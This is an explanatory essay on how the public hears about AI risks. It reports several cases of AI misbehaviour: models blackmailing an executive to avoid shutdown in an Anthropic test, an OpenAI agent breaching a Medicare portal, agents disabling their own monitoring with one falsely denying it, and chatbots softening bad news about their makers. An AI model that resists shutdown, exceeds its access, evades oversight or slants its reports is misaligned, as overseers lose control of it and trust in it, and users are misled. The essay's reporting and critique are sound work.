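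The same study does show that which AI risks people hear about depends on where they get their news. Right-leaning American outlets most often covered criminals and other malicious users of AI, while left-leaning ones concentrated on socioeconomic and environmental harms. Risks in how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, got less coverage.

### The opposite charge

Others think fear of AI is being manufactured. Huxiu recounts a video from September 2026 in which the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder described an agency's offer to pay her to warn viewers that AI would kill everyone. The agency would not say who was funding the offer. It had written the script, chosen the papers to cite and decided how frightened the presenter should look. Hossenfelder refused. This is one person's account, and there is no evidence showing who was behind the offer.

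The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, publicly advertised a job for someone to contact creators and people who edit short clips, and to "build the amplifier network" for its material. Someone who later sees several such clips may mistake them for independent warnings.

Huxiu makes a stronger case with an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025. Researchers gave AI models access to a fictional company's emails, which showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials. But the researchers had deliberately left the models almost no other options, and no model resorted to blackmail when it faced neither a shutdown nor a conflict over its goals. Many headlines and videos repeated the 96% figure without mentioning those conditions.

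In this case, leaving out true information increased alarm, while the rosier chatbot left out harms to reduce it. The experiment still had value, because it was meant to find out what models might do when they had few options. But a reader who saw only the headline would have learned little about how often to expect blackmail.

Anthropic can also profit from seeming to have a dangerously powerful product. When it announced Project Glasswing, it warned that advanced AI had crossed a dangerous threshold and, on the same page, gave the price of access for selected organisations. A warning that helps sales can still be correct.

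The two charges are compatible, because one company can exaggerate a distant danger while another plays down a present one. Both practices can leave people less able to respond when the evidence changes.

### Incidents reported months later

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

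People could not have worked around this delay by reading more widely, because nobody had published the story. Pew's 2026 survey also took place in June, so its respondents could not have reacted to the breach. A poll taken before news comes out can make the public look unresponsive to it.

On the other hand, AI companies have published a lot about their own failures. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had described 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October. Most dated from May or June. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but Anthropic still judged their behaviour misaligned because they had disregarded evidence that the systems were real.

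These reports make the AI case importantly different from tobacco, where the public had to wait for leaks. But outsiders don't know whether the nineteen published cases are nearly all of the incidents or a small fraction, and a company might find it easier to publish the ones that ended harmlessly.

Companies also can't report what they fail to detect. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems meant to monitor them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI noticed both times, but weakened monitoring could hide other failures.

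The US government may learn about some dangers before the public does. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There may be good reasons to keep some test results secret, such as those that include instructions for an attack. But without basic details about the framework, people can't tell whether a worrying result would lead to a public warning.

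### Chatbots on their own makers

A chatbot could also weaken a warning after it has become public. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models treat bad news about their own developer more gently. They chose 206 negative stories about seven AI companies and used 25 prompts to ask 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. They scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story.

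Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI were more favourable to their own companies than one would expect from how they treated other companies. The researchers found no evidence of this for models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. The result for Alibaba is less informative, because the automated search found only two suitable stories about it and the researchers had to add ten by hand.

The estimate for xAI was 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no favouritism and 1 means a model always answers entirely favourably about its own company and entirely unfavourably about the others. Grok 4.3 gave one of the most favourable answers after reading a post about Grok consulting Elon Musk's views before answering a question on Israel and Gaza. It replied "No changes needed" when asked how the user should change their behaviour towards xAI.

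A user would struggle to notice this softening, because any one gentle answer might be fair. Finke and Casper had to compare models and companies across many stories to find the pattern. Because they gave the models the bad news to discuss, their test shows how a chatbot might soften a warning, but not whether it would mention a warning the user hadn't heard.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI boom was to collapse, varying only the company the user was thinking of investing in. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Their answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

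The two studies' results agree for Anthropic but seem to conflict for OpenAI. The tasks may explain this, since one was about a company's own bad news and the other only mentioned the company in a question about the whole industry. Betley and colleagues warn against ranking companies by their results, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models. They also describe many of the biases as small.

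They found another bias when Claude models graded a set of answers. The models gave higher marks to answers labelled as coming from an older Claude model than to those labelled GPT-4o, although the same model had written them all. OpenAI's coding agent showed the reverse preference on one of two sets of answers. An instruction to be fair removed the bias in Claude but not in OpenAI's agent. If companies use AI to check other AI, this bias could lead it to miss incidents.

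Neither study shows that chatbots make people less responsive to danger. If a chatbot were equally gentle about every story, it would lower concern by the same amount each time, and concern could still rise with the seriousness of the news. Finke and Casper's selection process scored stories for reputational risk, and most of the scores are public. Researchers could use them to check whether the favouritism grows as the stories get worse, which would be closer to dampening. The studies are about companies' reputations and the AI industry's prospects, rather than how chatbots answer someone who asks whether AI is dangerous.

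### Which links look weak

Warnings about AI can still change minds when people read them. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, asked people about AI before and after they read several pages of articles. Views changed substantially among the 97 people whose articles warned of catastrophic risks. In the main experiment, which used neutral articles, describing AI in human terms made little or no difference. The readers were paid, had to pass a comprehension test, and gave their views straight after reading, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed the articles in a busy feed or whether the changes lasted.

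Platforms don't generally block alarming messages about AI from spreading either. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, in a post on X, of gambling with everyone's lives. The post got more than 100 million views, according to Huxiu. Musk, whose company runs X and competes with both labs, suggested that the post was a set-up. Friends had helped Coxon write it, and some of them arranged the first reposts, but nobody produced evidence of a wider plot. One famous post can't show how X treats ordinary warnings, but it shows that an alarming message about AI can reach a huge audience there.

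Reporting is the clearest weakness. The public did not learn of the Medicare breach for about three months, and companies still largely decide which incidents to describe and when. Detection is also a concern because agents have interfered with their own monitoring, but nobody can count the incidents this may have hidden. Chatbots from several companies soften bad news about their makers, slightly enough that a user would be unlikely to notice.

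The effect on attention is harder to judge. Paid posts about China and "woke" AI compete with warnings, but so does all other news, and the investigations didn't measure how many people missed a warning because of the posts. People do seem able to become concerned and act on it, as the opposition to data centres shows, but they can see data centres being built near their homes. Nobody living nearby would notice an AI agent entering a government database, so the public depends on someone reporting it.
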